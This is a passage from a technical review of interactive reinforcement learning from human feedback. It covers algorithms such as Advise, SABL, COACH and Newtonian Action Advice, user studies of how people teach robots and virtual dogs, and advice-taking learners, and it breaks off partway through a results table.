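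The algorithm combines several teachers by multiplying the evidence from each. Suppose a teacher with C = 0.9 labels an action "right", and two teachers with C = 0.6 label it "wrong". The first label favours the action by 9 to 1, and the other two together count against it by 2.25 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 1 in favour, although a majority vote would have rejected the action. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) later added a rule for requesting labels only on the actions the learner is most uncertain about. This sped up learning in most of the paper's tasks, again with simulated teachers.

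People judge some situations more reliably than others, which a single C for each teacher can't represent. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, give the example of a teacher who doesn't understand how far a robot arm can bend. This teacher will give good feedback in most positions but bad feedback near the arm's limits.

Their algorithm, REPaIR, checks feedback separately for each state and action. It records the highest total reward from any attempt that included the action, then rescales these records so that the lowest for any action is 0 and the highest is 1. The result is the learner's trust in positive feedback about the action, and 1 minus the result is its trust in negative feedback. The algorithm keeps feedback it trusts highly, reverses feedback it trusts very little and discards the rest. When the researchers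 combined REPaIR with policy shaping, for instance, they kept feedback with a trust of at least 0.35 and reversed feedback with a trust of 0.05 or less.

In a simulated task of sorting objects into two bins, the share of states in which the teacher was correct ranged from 0% to 100%. At every level, policy shaping with REPaIR did at least as well as policy shaping alone would be expected to do if its designer did not know how reliable the teacher was. The designer still had to choose the two thresholds for each task and algorithm.

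Both approaches need a correct programmed reward, as Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge, so they are no help when the teacher is the only source of information about the goal, as in TAMER. They are useful when the reward is slow to learn from, for example because it comes only at the end of the task. They would also classify a teacher as unreliable for wanting something that the reward function leaves out. Yamagata and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a low estimate of C could alert the people running the system to a mistake in the reward function.

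### Human teachers in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues were the first to test Advise with human teachers. They recruited 26 volunteers, who played Pac-Man for five minutes and then judged recorded games, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to respond, which avoided the problem of delayed feedback. The researchers set C to 0.7 for everyone, gave each person's labels to a Q-learner, and measured its average performance over 1,000 games.

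| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

People produced better labels than the simulated teacher, although Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated teacher's to be the best. The program used one strategy that always won and labelled any departure from it as wrong, even when the move belonged to another winning strategy, whereas people approved of several good moves. The assumption that each state has one best action simplifies the mathematics of Advise, but it made the simulated teacher worse than a person. This is a reason to be cautious about the many results in this field that rely on simulated teachers.

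On average, the volunteers gave no label for 30% of the moves. Advise ignores silence, but Cederborg and colleagues also tried counting it as a "right" or a "wrong" label. Counting it as "right" worked best, even for people told that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. This might mean people tend to stay silent when they are content.

However, counting silence as approval may have helped simply because most of the moves in the recordings were good, as Cederborg and colleagues recognise. The moves were the experimenters' own and were much better than random ones. Labelling every recorded move "right" also worked better than labelling every one "wrong".

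### Working out what each teacher's silence means

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) argued in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that the meaning of silence depends on the teacher. Some dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so when they do nothing, the dog has probably made a mistake. If a teacher only punishes, silence suggests that the behaviour was correct.

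Their algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), uses three numbers to describe a teacher. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, which plays the same role as 1 − C in Advise. After an action that seems correct, the teacher stays silent with probability μ⁺, and after one that seems wrong, with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is therefore

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was correct;
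- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if it was wrong.

A teacher who focuses on rewards might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones, so it favours a mistake by about 6 to 1. An explicit reward or punishment is stronger evidence, at 19 to 1, but two silences are stronger than either, at about 38 to 1. For a balanced teacher, with μ⁺ = μ⁻, silence is equally likely after correct and wrong actions, so it doesn't change SABL's estimate. Jeon and colleagues later generalised this idea, arguing that when people can choose between several kinds of feedback, their choice is informative too.

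Since the designer rarely knows a teacher's strategy in advance, Loftin and colleagues developed a second version, Inferring SABL (I-SABL). It uses explicit feedback to identify some of the correct actions, then checks how often the teacher was silent after correct and incorrect ones. The learner chooses the action with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

The first part is the surplus from Advise. The algorithm calculates β from the teacher's record, and β can be positive, negative or close to zero. I-SABL can infer what silence means only because its designers fix ε below 0.5 in advance, which assumes that the teacher's explicit feedback is usually right.

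*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes more fully how people taught. In its online studies, participants trained a cartoon dog to run towards rats that approached from 12 points around the screen. Volunteers, many of whom had experience of training dogs, focused on rewards in 125 of 227 sessions, gave balanced feedback in 93, focused on punishment in six and were mostly silent in three. Among paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about 86% of sessions were balanced. Whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference.

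These studies also provide a rare measurement of how consistent people are. Explicit feedback from the volunteers was wrong about 8.5% of the time, and feedback from one group of paid workers about 3.4%, so C was roughly 0.92 and 0.97. Both are well above the 0.55 and 0.8 that Griffith and colleagues had simulated. But it is easy to see whether a dog is running towards a rat, and people would presumably make more mistakes in a harder task.

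In the first study with volunteers, the dog learned the correct response to all 12 positions in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% for an algorithm similar to TAMER and 19% for one similar to Cobot's. Because SABL assumed a balanced teacher in this study, it ignored silence, so its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit feedback. It treated each piece of feedback as evidence about the correct action, whereas the other two averaged numerical rewards. It also used only the latest feedback on each action, so a teacher who pressed the wrong key could correct the mistake.

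The second study was a better test of whether silence is useful. The dog learned every response in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL. I-SABL outperformed SABL only after the dog had learned about three-quarters of the responses, presumably because it first needed explicit feedback to work out the teacher's strategy. Most of these teachers focused on rewards, so silence was unusually informative. The benefit would probably be smaller with the paid workers, who responded to most actions.

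In simulations with artificial teachers in a 15 × 15 grid, misreading silence could greatly slow learning or make it fail. The table gives the average number of steps each algorithm took to identify the right policy out of 192 possibilities. "Failed" means the algorithm did not find the policy in most runs.

| Teacher's actual strategy | I-SABL | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, assuming reward-focused | SABL, assuming punishment-focused |
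|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time with the two unbalanced teachers, but interpreting it as the opposite of what the teacher meant usually prevented learning. I-SABL avoided both problems with little drawback. With the punishment-focused teacher, it needed only about 15 explicit responses, because the teacher had less to punish as the learner improved.

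SABL and I-SABL assume that each teacher keeps to one strategy. In the first volunteer study, about 85% of sessions fitted this assumption, and the most common change was from focusing on rewards to giving balanced feedback. One participant ignored the dog's mistakes throughout, and rewarded every correct response at first but only some of them once the dog had improved. Early in the session, silence therefore meant that the dog had made a mistake, but later it could follow either a mistake or a correct response. A model with one fixed strategy cannot represent this change.

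## 2017: evaluations that depend on how the learner already behaves

Several groups of teachers had praised their learners less as training went on, including Cobot's users and the people in the longest of Ho and colleagues' dog experiments. They may have got tired, but they may also have been judging each action against what they had come to expect from the learner, so that a good action got less praise once it was routine. TAMER, Advise and SABL are all based on the assumption that people don't judge actions this way.

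In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that a teacher's response to an action changes with how the learner usually behaves. Fading praise is not enough to show this, because tiredness would also cause it. They therefore looked for cases where the same action earned praise from some teachers and punishment from others, which tiredness would not cause.

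### The same step by three different dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited participants on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told the participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

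Each participant watched three walks and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The slider's labels included scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats, with "do nothing" at zero. On the first two walks, the dog behaved as its history suggested. On the third, every dog took the detour, regardless of the feedback it had received. The table shows how participants rated the first step of the third walk.

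| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero (Wilcoxon signed-rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, so now improving | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright, so unchanged | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good, so now getting worse | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

The ratings differed across the three groups (Kruskal-Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, ratings for formerly bad dogs differed from those for each of the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both), but those two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

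This is good evidence that people's feedback depends on the learner's record. Tiredness can't explain it, since all participants were at the same point in the session. The evidence that people actively praised the improving dog is weaker, because a two-sided test of that result would not have reached the usual 5% threshold. The groups were also small. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report their sizes, but the test statistics suggest roughly 15 to 20 people per group.

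The experiment also made the dog's past behavior unusually obvious. Participants had a label and an example before they started, whereas most teachers have to work out how a learner usually behaves by watching it.

### Comparing an action with the learner's average

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage, which is the action value Q minus the state value V. Suppose a learner can take three actions in some state, with action values of 0, 1 and 2, and behaves optimally everywhere else. The action values stay the same whatever the learner does in this state, but V depends on which action it usually picks.

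| The learner almost always picks | V | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| The middle action | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| The best action | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A teacher gives the middle action about +1 if the learner usually does worse and about −1 if it usually does better. A teacher can therefore reward a mediocre action at first and punish it later without changing their mind about the goal.

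Praise for the best action fades for the same reason. If the learner picks the best action with probability p and the worst one otherwise, V is 2p, so the advantage of the best action is 2 − 2p. This is 2 when the learner never picks the best action, 1 when it does so half the time, 0.2 at 90%, and 0 when it always does. Once the learner's policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so a teacher who gives feedback this way no longer gives praise.

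MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers deliberately adjust their feedback to the animal's current behaviour. They reduce rewards for behaviour the animal has adopted, give bigger rewards for bigger improvements, and reward rough approximations that they later punish. The rat that learns to pull a chain is an example. A learner designed for feedback that resembles the advantage would not be misled when the trainer's standards rise, whereas Advise would be.

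However, the dog experiment is better evidence that people's feedback depends on the learner's policy than that it matches the advantage. An alright dog that takes its usual detour is doing no better or worse than before, so the advantage of that first step should be zero. People gave it −18.3, which was nominally harsher than their rating for a good dog that had got worse. They may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored their feedback on the first two walks. They may also have been comparing the dog partly with its own past and partly with the route they wanted.

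The experiments by Ho and colleagues also suggest something in between. The teachers still rewarded correct steps after several perfect days, when the advantage would have been zero. But Ho and colleagues' model of rewards as messages ignores the learner's habits, so it cannot explain why the same step would please one teacher and displease another.

### How COACH uses the teacher's feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for this kind of feedback, called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). Ordinary actor-critic algorithms have two parts. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters θ, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step turned out than expected. The critic's output is an estimate of the advantage, and the algorithm uses it to adjust the actor. If people already give feedback that resembles the advantage, the learner doesn't need a critic.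 COACH puts the teacher's feedback f in its place:

Δθ = α × ∇π(s, a) × f / π(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate, and moving the parameters along the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes action a more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner receiving more feedback on actions it takes more often.

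Suppose the can-collecting robot chooses between the kitchen and the desk with equal probability and has one adjustable preference for each. With a learning rate of 0.05, a +1 for setting off for the kitchen raises that preference by 0.025 and lowers the other by 0.025. The probability of choosing the kitchen rises from 50% to about 51%. If the teacher gives no feedback, f is zero and the policy doesn't change, so the robot doesn't forget what it has learned.

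COACH has no reward model. It can keep following its policy after the teacher leaves, but it can't predict what the teacher would think of any other behavior.

### What the convergence proof assumes

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical guarantee. If the learner visits states and chooses actions as its policy π dictates, the update leads to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, provided that on average

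f = Q^π(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any quantity that doesn't depend on the action. If v is zero, the teacher's feedback equals the action value. If v is V^π(s), it equals the advantage. The choice of v makes no difference because its average effect on the parameters is

Σ π(s, a) × [∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)] × v(s) = v(s) × ∇ Σ π(s, a) = 0

The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A teacher who adds 0.4 to every evaluation would therefore make COACH's updates noisier but would not push them in the wrong direction on average.

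To give feedback of this form, a teacher has to know the learner's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that this would strictly require the teacher to "peer inside" the learner, but say that in practice people estimate the policy by watching what the learner does.

If the teacher's only mistake in this estimate is how often the robot chooses the kitchen over the desk, the error affects V and cancels out. But if the teacher approves of the kitchen because they expect the robot to pick up ten cans there, when at present it usually wanders past them, they have overestimated Q for the kitchen and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also does not cover a teacher who gives +1 for every improvement, whatever its size, because the feedback has to match the size of Q or the advantage as well as its sign.

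### Delayed feedback and longer sequences

For robots that act many times a second, MacGlashan and colleagues developed Real-time COACH. It assumes that feedback refers to the action d steps ago, to allow for the teacher's reaction time. It then spreads the feedback over earlier actions using an eligibility trace, a running record of what the learner has recently done:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

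θ ← θ + α × f × e

In the first line, s and a are the state and action from d steps ago. The decay rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older actions fade from the trace. The learner can keep several traces with different decay rates, and the teacher chooses between them, for instance by pressing different buttons.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that this version does not account for the task's discount factor γ. In their example, a learner can go right for a reward of 10, or go left for a reward of 4 followed by another 10. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. If the teacher gives these rewards as feedback, COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and always goes left. Shah and colleagues argue that COACH can also settle on a poor policy when the teacher gives 1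 for each correct action and 0 for each wrong one, though it should still converge if the feedback equals the advantage.

Their own version, E-COACH, multiplies feedback at step t by γ^t and does not let the trace decay. They prove it converges with all three types of feedback, as long as the teacher is consistent. But the proof for correct-or-wrong feedback sums over an infinite series of correct actions, so it doesn't rule out positive circuits in a task that ends at the goal.

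### Comparing algorithms with simulated teachers

Before testing on a real robot, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a simulated grid. The learner had to cross from one corner to another for a reward of 5, while avoiding a row of cells that each gave a reward of -1. They ran each algorithm 99 times with each of three simulated teachers.

| Teacher's feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
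|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own rewards | Did best | Could fail to learn | Did poorly without a trace; with one, learned reasonable behaviour more slowly than Q-learning |
| Mainly +1 for each correct action | Did poorly, because it avoided finishing | Did best | Did almost as well as TAMER |
| The advantage | Still did poorly in 14% of runs after 100 attempts | Never improved in 29% of runs | Did best |

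Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH handled feedback it was not designed for better than the others did, although it needed a trace to learn from the task's own rewards.

TAMER's results with advantage feedback may be misleading, because MacGlashan and colleagues' update rule for TAMER adds each evaluation to a running total, whereas the original algorithm moves a prediction towards each evaluation. The simulated teacher also calculated the advantage from the learner's actual policy, so the experiment tested COACH with the perfectly informed teacher that its proof assumes.

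### Training a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues then used Real-time COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose to move forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. Its inputs were features of the camera image that the researchers had designed to pick out a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The trainer, one of the paper's co-authors, used a Nintendo Wii controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1.

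The trainer taught the robot five behaviours:

- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near;
- turn away from the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near;
- follow the ball;
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder;
- go to the cylinder.

Each took less than two minutes to train, including the time spent checking that it worked.

The trainer taught the last two behaviours in stages. To get the robot to alternate between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and then turn away, did the same with the cylinder, and finally put both out together. To get it to go to the cylinder, the trainer used the ball as a lure. The robot first learned to follow the ball, then followed it to the cylinder, where it received a +4.

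Rewarding a whole sequence like this required a very long trace. The +4 button used a decay rate of 0.9999 per step, so an action from two minutes earlier would still get about 70% of the credit given to the latest one. The +1 and −1 buttons used a decay rate of 0.95, so the credit halved about every half second.

TAMER, using the same image features, learned only the first three behaviours. It can't reinforce a long sequence of actions, so training with a lure failed. It also tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones, so when the robot was supposed to alternate, it had lost some of its training on the ball and drifted off course.

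#### How a reward made TAMER abandon a correct action

MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case to show how this forgetting could happen. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it could see the ball, and to move forward when it could see only the cylinder. They taught it to stay still by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, then taught it to move forward. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

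TAMER adds up rapid presses, so it had learned to predict a large reward for staying still. A single press gave a smaller reward than predicted, so TAMER lowered its prediction. Suppose it predicted 5 for staying still and 4 for moving forward. With a step size of 0.3, a reward of 1 would reduce the prediction for staying still to 5 + 0.3 × (1 − 5) = 3.8, and moving forward would become the preferred action. Because TAMER learns from the size of a reward, fading praise can make the robot abandon an action that the trainer still praises. With COACH, any positive reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

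This example shows that TAMER can unlearn a correct action in response to praise, but not how often it would do so with ordinary users. The only trainer in the TurtleBot study was a co-author who knew how COACH worked and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, which suits COACH and harms TAMER. A trainer who kept giving the same reward for the same action might have had much less trouble with TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and report no success rates or repeated trials.

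The robot also used a variant of COACH that adjusts its preferences for actions directly instead of following the gradient of the policy, so the convergence proof does not strictly apply to that variant. The study still shows that someone who understands the algorithm can use it to train a real robot very quickly. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues later extended COACH to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019).

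### How well people can tell what a learner has learned

MacGlashan and colleagues suggested studying how people understand a learner's policy and where they misunderstand it. More recent work indicates that people can follow a learner's overall progress fairly well but are less reliable at judging what produces it.

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One was learning to clean a room without breaking vases, and the other to push a box of medicine across a table. The viewers' estimates of how much each robot had learned rose steadily. The viewers also noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the pushing robot learned faster later, which matched the robots' rewards.

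However, viewers sometimes credited the robots with goals and reasoning they did not have. In earlier interviews with nine people, for example, participants inferred that a program wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function did not include safety. COACH's proof also requires the teacher to know what the robot will go on to do after each action, which is much more than knowing that it has roughly half learned a task.

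People may even respond to learning that isn't happening. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot only looked as if it was learning, because it followed a script or moved its gaze, but teachers still exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it. Conversely, a robot that constantly updates its policy may not seem to be learning until the change is large enough to see. Many of these studies involved demonstrations, but the same problem would affect evaluations, because feedback that depends on the learner's policy must depend on the policy the teacher thinks the learner has.

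### Higher standards for a competent robot

The closest recent counterpart to the dog experiment is *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people supervised a robot arm as it tried to put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could push the arm onto the right path whenever they liked. The arm was set to succeed without help in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. Participants believed the arm was learning from their corrections, but it was following a script.

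People usually corrected the competent robot sooner than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and so to step in later. When the arm's motion made its target clear, people stepped in with an average of 16% of the path still to go for the competent robot, compared with 4% for the incompetent one. They also missed 3% of the corrections that the competent robot needed, compared with 11% for the incompetent one. But they needlessly corrected the competent robot in 10% of the trials in which it would have succeeded, compared with 2% for the incompetent one.

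Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. This fits the finding that people judged a detour more kindly when the dog had previously behaved badly. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that they got tired because the incompetent robot needed correcting three times as often.

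These were physical corrections, so people may not adjust ratings in the same way. The timing analysis also treated the corrections as independent, although each person made many, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have overstated the statistical significance.

### How teaching changes over a session

Other recent studies have measured changes during teaching without establishing what caused them. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, found that the share of people who did more teaching after receiving positive feedback fell over five rounds, from 54% to 29% in one group and from 47% to 27% in another. The share may have fallen because people were satisfied or because they were bored.

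In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), children taught a robot by giving it feedback. Their feedback was correct 89% of the time in a game about body parts and 74% of the time in a grammar game. The median time they spent on each round of the body parts game fell from 12.6 seconds in the first five rounds to 9.3 seconds in the last five, but it did not change significantly in the grammar game. These times do not show whether the children also became harder to please.

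Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, asked more directly what prompts people to teach. In the survey about the cleaning robot and the robot arm, the same 34 people had also described how they would help each robot at each stage, and the paper analysed these answers. Some compared the robot with its own past, such as "the robots aim has improved a lot", while others compared it with the task's requirements, such as "it fails to even touch the box". Algorithms that assume only one of these standards will therefore misread some feedback, and people who use both could produce the pattern of ratings in the dog experiment.

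The participants' aims also seemed to shift during training, from having the robot master parts of the task to having it complete the whole task. Some said they would deliberately do nothing, either to let the robot explore or because it had already mastered the task. COACH would leave the policy unchanged either way, which is probably what these teachers would want. But the participants were only imagining how they would teach, and might behave differently with a robot that responded to them.

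## 1996 to 2021: advice in words before large language models

Many teachers, like Sophie's, want to tell a learner what to do next as well as judge what it has just done. With words, a teacher can suggest an action, say when it applies and explain what matters. But a learner can misunderstand a sentence in more ways than it can misunderstand a button press. Suppose someone is talking to the can-collecting robot:

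- "Take that one" doesn't specify which of three cans the person means.
- "Turn left" may apply only this time, or whenever the robot comes to this junction.
- "The kitchen" may be praise for having gone there, an instruction to go there, or a description of where the cans are.
- "You could try the kitchen" may be a polite order, or a suggestion the robot can drop if it finds no cans.
- "Check the galley" is no help to a robot that knows the room only as the kitchen.

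Najar and Chetouani distinguish general advice from contextual advice. General advice states the conditions under which it applies, as in "If your bin is empty, go to the kitchen." It is less likely to be misunderstood, but the teacher has to anticipate situations and know what the robot can sense. Contextual advice, such as "go left," depends on what is happening when the teacher gives it. It is easier to give, but the learner has to work out which features of the situation prompted it.

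Designers have often avoided some of these problems by accepting only one kind of message. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, keeps evaluations separate from suggestions about the next action.

### Advice as part of a neural network

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) removed most of the ambiguity by having the teacher write advice in a simple programming language with if-then rules and loops. The teacher watched the learner and could add advice at any time. The learner used Q-learning, with a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The system turned each piece of advice into new units in that network.

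Suppose the advice is "IF the kitchen door is open AND the bin is empty THEN go to the kitchen". The system could add a unit that receives 4 points from each condition that holds and switches on when the total exceeds 6. The unit switches on only when both conditions hold, because together they give 8 points and one alone gives 4. A connection from this unit then raises the estimated value of going to the kitchen.

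These connections are ordinary network weights, so Q-learning keeps adjusting them. If trips to the kitchen earn little reward, the connection weakens and the robot stops following the advice. Learning can also refine the rule, for instance by making the unit respond to the time of day if the kitchen has cans only in the afternoon.

The programming language specified which action the teacher meant, when the advice applied and what every word meant, so the learner had to work out only the strength of the advice. Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice produced statistically significant gains in reward no matter when in training the teacher gave it, and that further advice could produce further gains.

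The learner discovers that advice is bad by following it and receiving less environmental reward than it expected. This works well for an instruction like "go to the kitchen" but less well for a prohibition like "never go to the kitchen", because a robot that obeys the prohibition collects no evidence about the kitchen. It can unlearn the prohibition only if it sometimes disobeys it.

Shavlik and Maclin later took a different approach, treating advice as a constraint such as "if this condition holds, the value of this action is at least 1". The learner incurs a penalty for violating the constraint, but may still do so if its experience contradicts the advice strongly enough. In Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues' *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2006), the penalty shrinks as the learner gains experience. Good and bad advice therefore lose influence at the same rate, even without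 evidence that the bad advice is bad. By the time good advice has faded, the learner should have enough experience to manage without it.

### English advice for simulated footballers

In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) tried to let people give advice in English, because few people want to learn a programming language to do so. Their learners played keepaway, a part of simulated robot football in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two opponents on a 20-metre square pitch. The keeper with the ball chooses whether to hold it or pass to a teammate, and the environmental reward grows with the time the keepers keep the ball.

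The researchers first needed to translate English into CLANG, a formal language for coaching simulated teams. They wrote English versions of 500 CLANG statements from a coaching competition, and a program learned translation rules from these pairs. To translate "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", the program replaces "player 2 has the ball" with a formal condition and "pass to player 10" with a formal action, then combines them into a rule. It translated about a third of new sentences perfectly, and most of its other translations were largely correct.

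Kuhlmann and colleagues tested the learner's use of advice separately, with rules written in CLANG. Whenever a rule's conditions held, an "advice unit" added 2 to the value of the action it recommended, or subtracted 2 if the rule advised against the action. The learner chose actions by adding this number to its own estimate of each action's value.

The learner can cancel bad advice by changing its own estimate. Suppose holding the ball is worth 10 and passing is worth 9, but a rule recommends passing and adds 2 to its value. The total for passing is 11, so the keeper passes. Passing turns out to be worth only 9, so the keeper lowers its own estimate. Once that estimate falls below 8, the total is below 10 and the keeper goes back to holding the ball.

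The researchers compared five training runs with each of four pieces of advice against five runs with none:

| Advice | Result |
|---|---|
| Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres | Consistently better play |
| Pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the pitch if it contains no opponents | Better play |
| Pass to a teammate if no opponent is in the way | Somewhat better play |
| Don't pass along the edge of the pitch | No consistent benefit |

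Kuhlmann and colleagues were surprised that the advice to hold the ball improved the keepers' play without making them learn faster. This may be because the rules used information missing from the learner's 13 inputs, such as whether a quarter of the pitch was empty. If so, the learner could not have fully cancelled the advice with its own estimates, so the benefit would last, but bad advice of this kind would also be harder to cancel completely.

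Combining several pieces of advice usually worked better than giving none, but worse than giving just one. Kuhlmann and colleagues suspect that rules recommending different actions cancelled each other out. The system treated "should" as worth 2 points in every rule, so a teacher could not indicate which rule mattered more.

### Advice that only the teacher can overrule

In Krening and Feigh's *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), the teacher only has to say "up", "down", "left" or "right". The learner obeys immediately and keeps going in that direction for a set number of steps, much as a moving object continues until friction stops it. The learner then returns to ordinary reinforcement learning. Krening and Feigh suggest that each piece of advice last between two and eight seconds. At two steps per second, 2.5 seconds of advice would cover five steps.

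The learner also stores the advice for each state in which it follows it, and follows it again whenever it returns to that state. "Right" therefore applies to the next few steps and to later visits to the same states, whether the teacher meant now or always. If the teacher later says "down" in one of those states, the new advice replaces the old.

Krening and Feigh tested this in a game in which the learner had to find an injured person and take them to an exit while avoiding radiation. When each piece of advice lasted five steps, a simulated teacher had to say only "down" and "right" for the learner to finish in ten steps on every attempt. Four words were enough to guide the learner along a slightly longer route that stayed further from the radiation. The learner kept to this route because the teacher had chosen it, even though it earned a reward of 100 and the shorter one earned 102.

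In states with stored advice, the learner always follows the advice. It keeps updating its own estimates from the environmental reward, but it doesn't act on them in those states, even if they give good evidence that the advice is bad. The teacher has to notice the problem and give different advice. Krening and Feigh chose this design deliberately, arguing that people feel powerless when a learner eventually ignores their instructions. They also found that following advice only some of the time increased frustration.

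This relies heavily on the teacher's attention. In one simulation, the learner applied earlier advice to go "right" in a square beside a wall. It repeatedly walked into the wall because the simulated teacher gave advice only 20% of the time and took many attempts to correct it. Krening and Feigh expect that a person would have stepped in quickly. That is likely while someone is watching, but an unattended learner could keep walking into the wall indefinitely.

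They also had 24 people without machine learning expertise train this learner and one that used Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping. The participants found the Newtonian learner less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used their input. It also needed less training time and earned more reward, although the participants gave the two learners about the same amount of input.

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of making advice persist. People could only tell the policy shaping learner whether its actions were good or bad, which gave it less information than the other learner got from being told the right direction. The policy shaping learner also had to classify each spoken judgement as positive or negative, using software trained on film reviews, while the other learner only had to recognise four words.

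### Learning what an instruction means

All these systems were given the meaning of each word or command in advance. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) let the teacher choose a signal for each action without telling the robot what the signal meant. The robot could recognise a set of hand gestures and treated them as instructions, but it had to learn which action each one referred to.

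The robot learned this from evaluations, environmental reward or both. It kept a preference for each action in each state, as many reinforcement learners do, and also a preference for each action given each gesture. Suppose the teacher points left when an object is on the table, and the robot picks the object up. If the teacher nods, the robot raises its preference for picking things up in that state and its preference for picking things up when it sees that gesture, both by the same amount. If the teacher shakes their head, it lowers both preferences.

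The second preference is useful because the same gesture can appear in many states. After a few nods, the robot can respond correctly to the gesture in a state it has never visited. To choose between the gesture and its own policy, it compares its confidence in each, measured by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions. For example, if those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1 for the gesture, and 0.3 and 0.25 for the robot's own policy, the gaps are 0.7 and 0.05, so the robot follows the gesture.

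Without instructions, the robot needs to learn a preference for every action in every state, which makes 800 preferences for 100 states and eight actions. With eight gestures, it needs only 8 × 8 = 64 preferences to interpret them, plus a record of which gesture goes with each of the 100 states, for a total of 164 items.

Najar and colleagues simulated 1,000 training sessions for each version of the robot, on an object-sorting task and a maze. The table gives the 99th percentile of the number of steps the robot needed to learn the task with perfect teachers.

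| Source of learning | Sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental reward | 2,476 (716 sessions never found the shortest solution) | About 25,000 |
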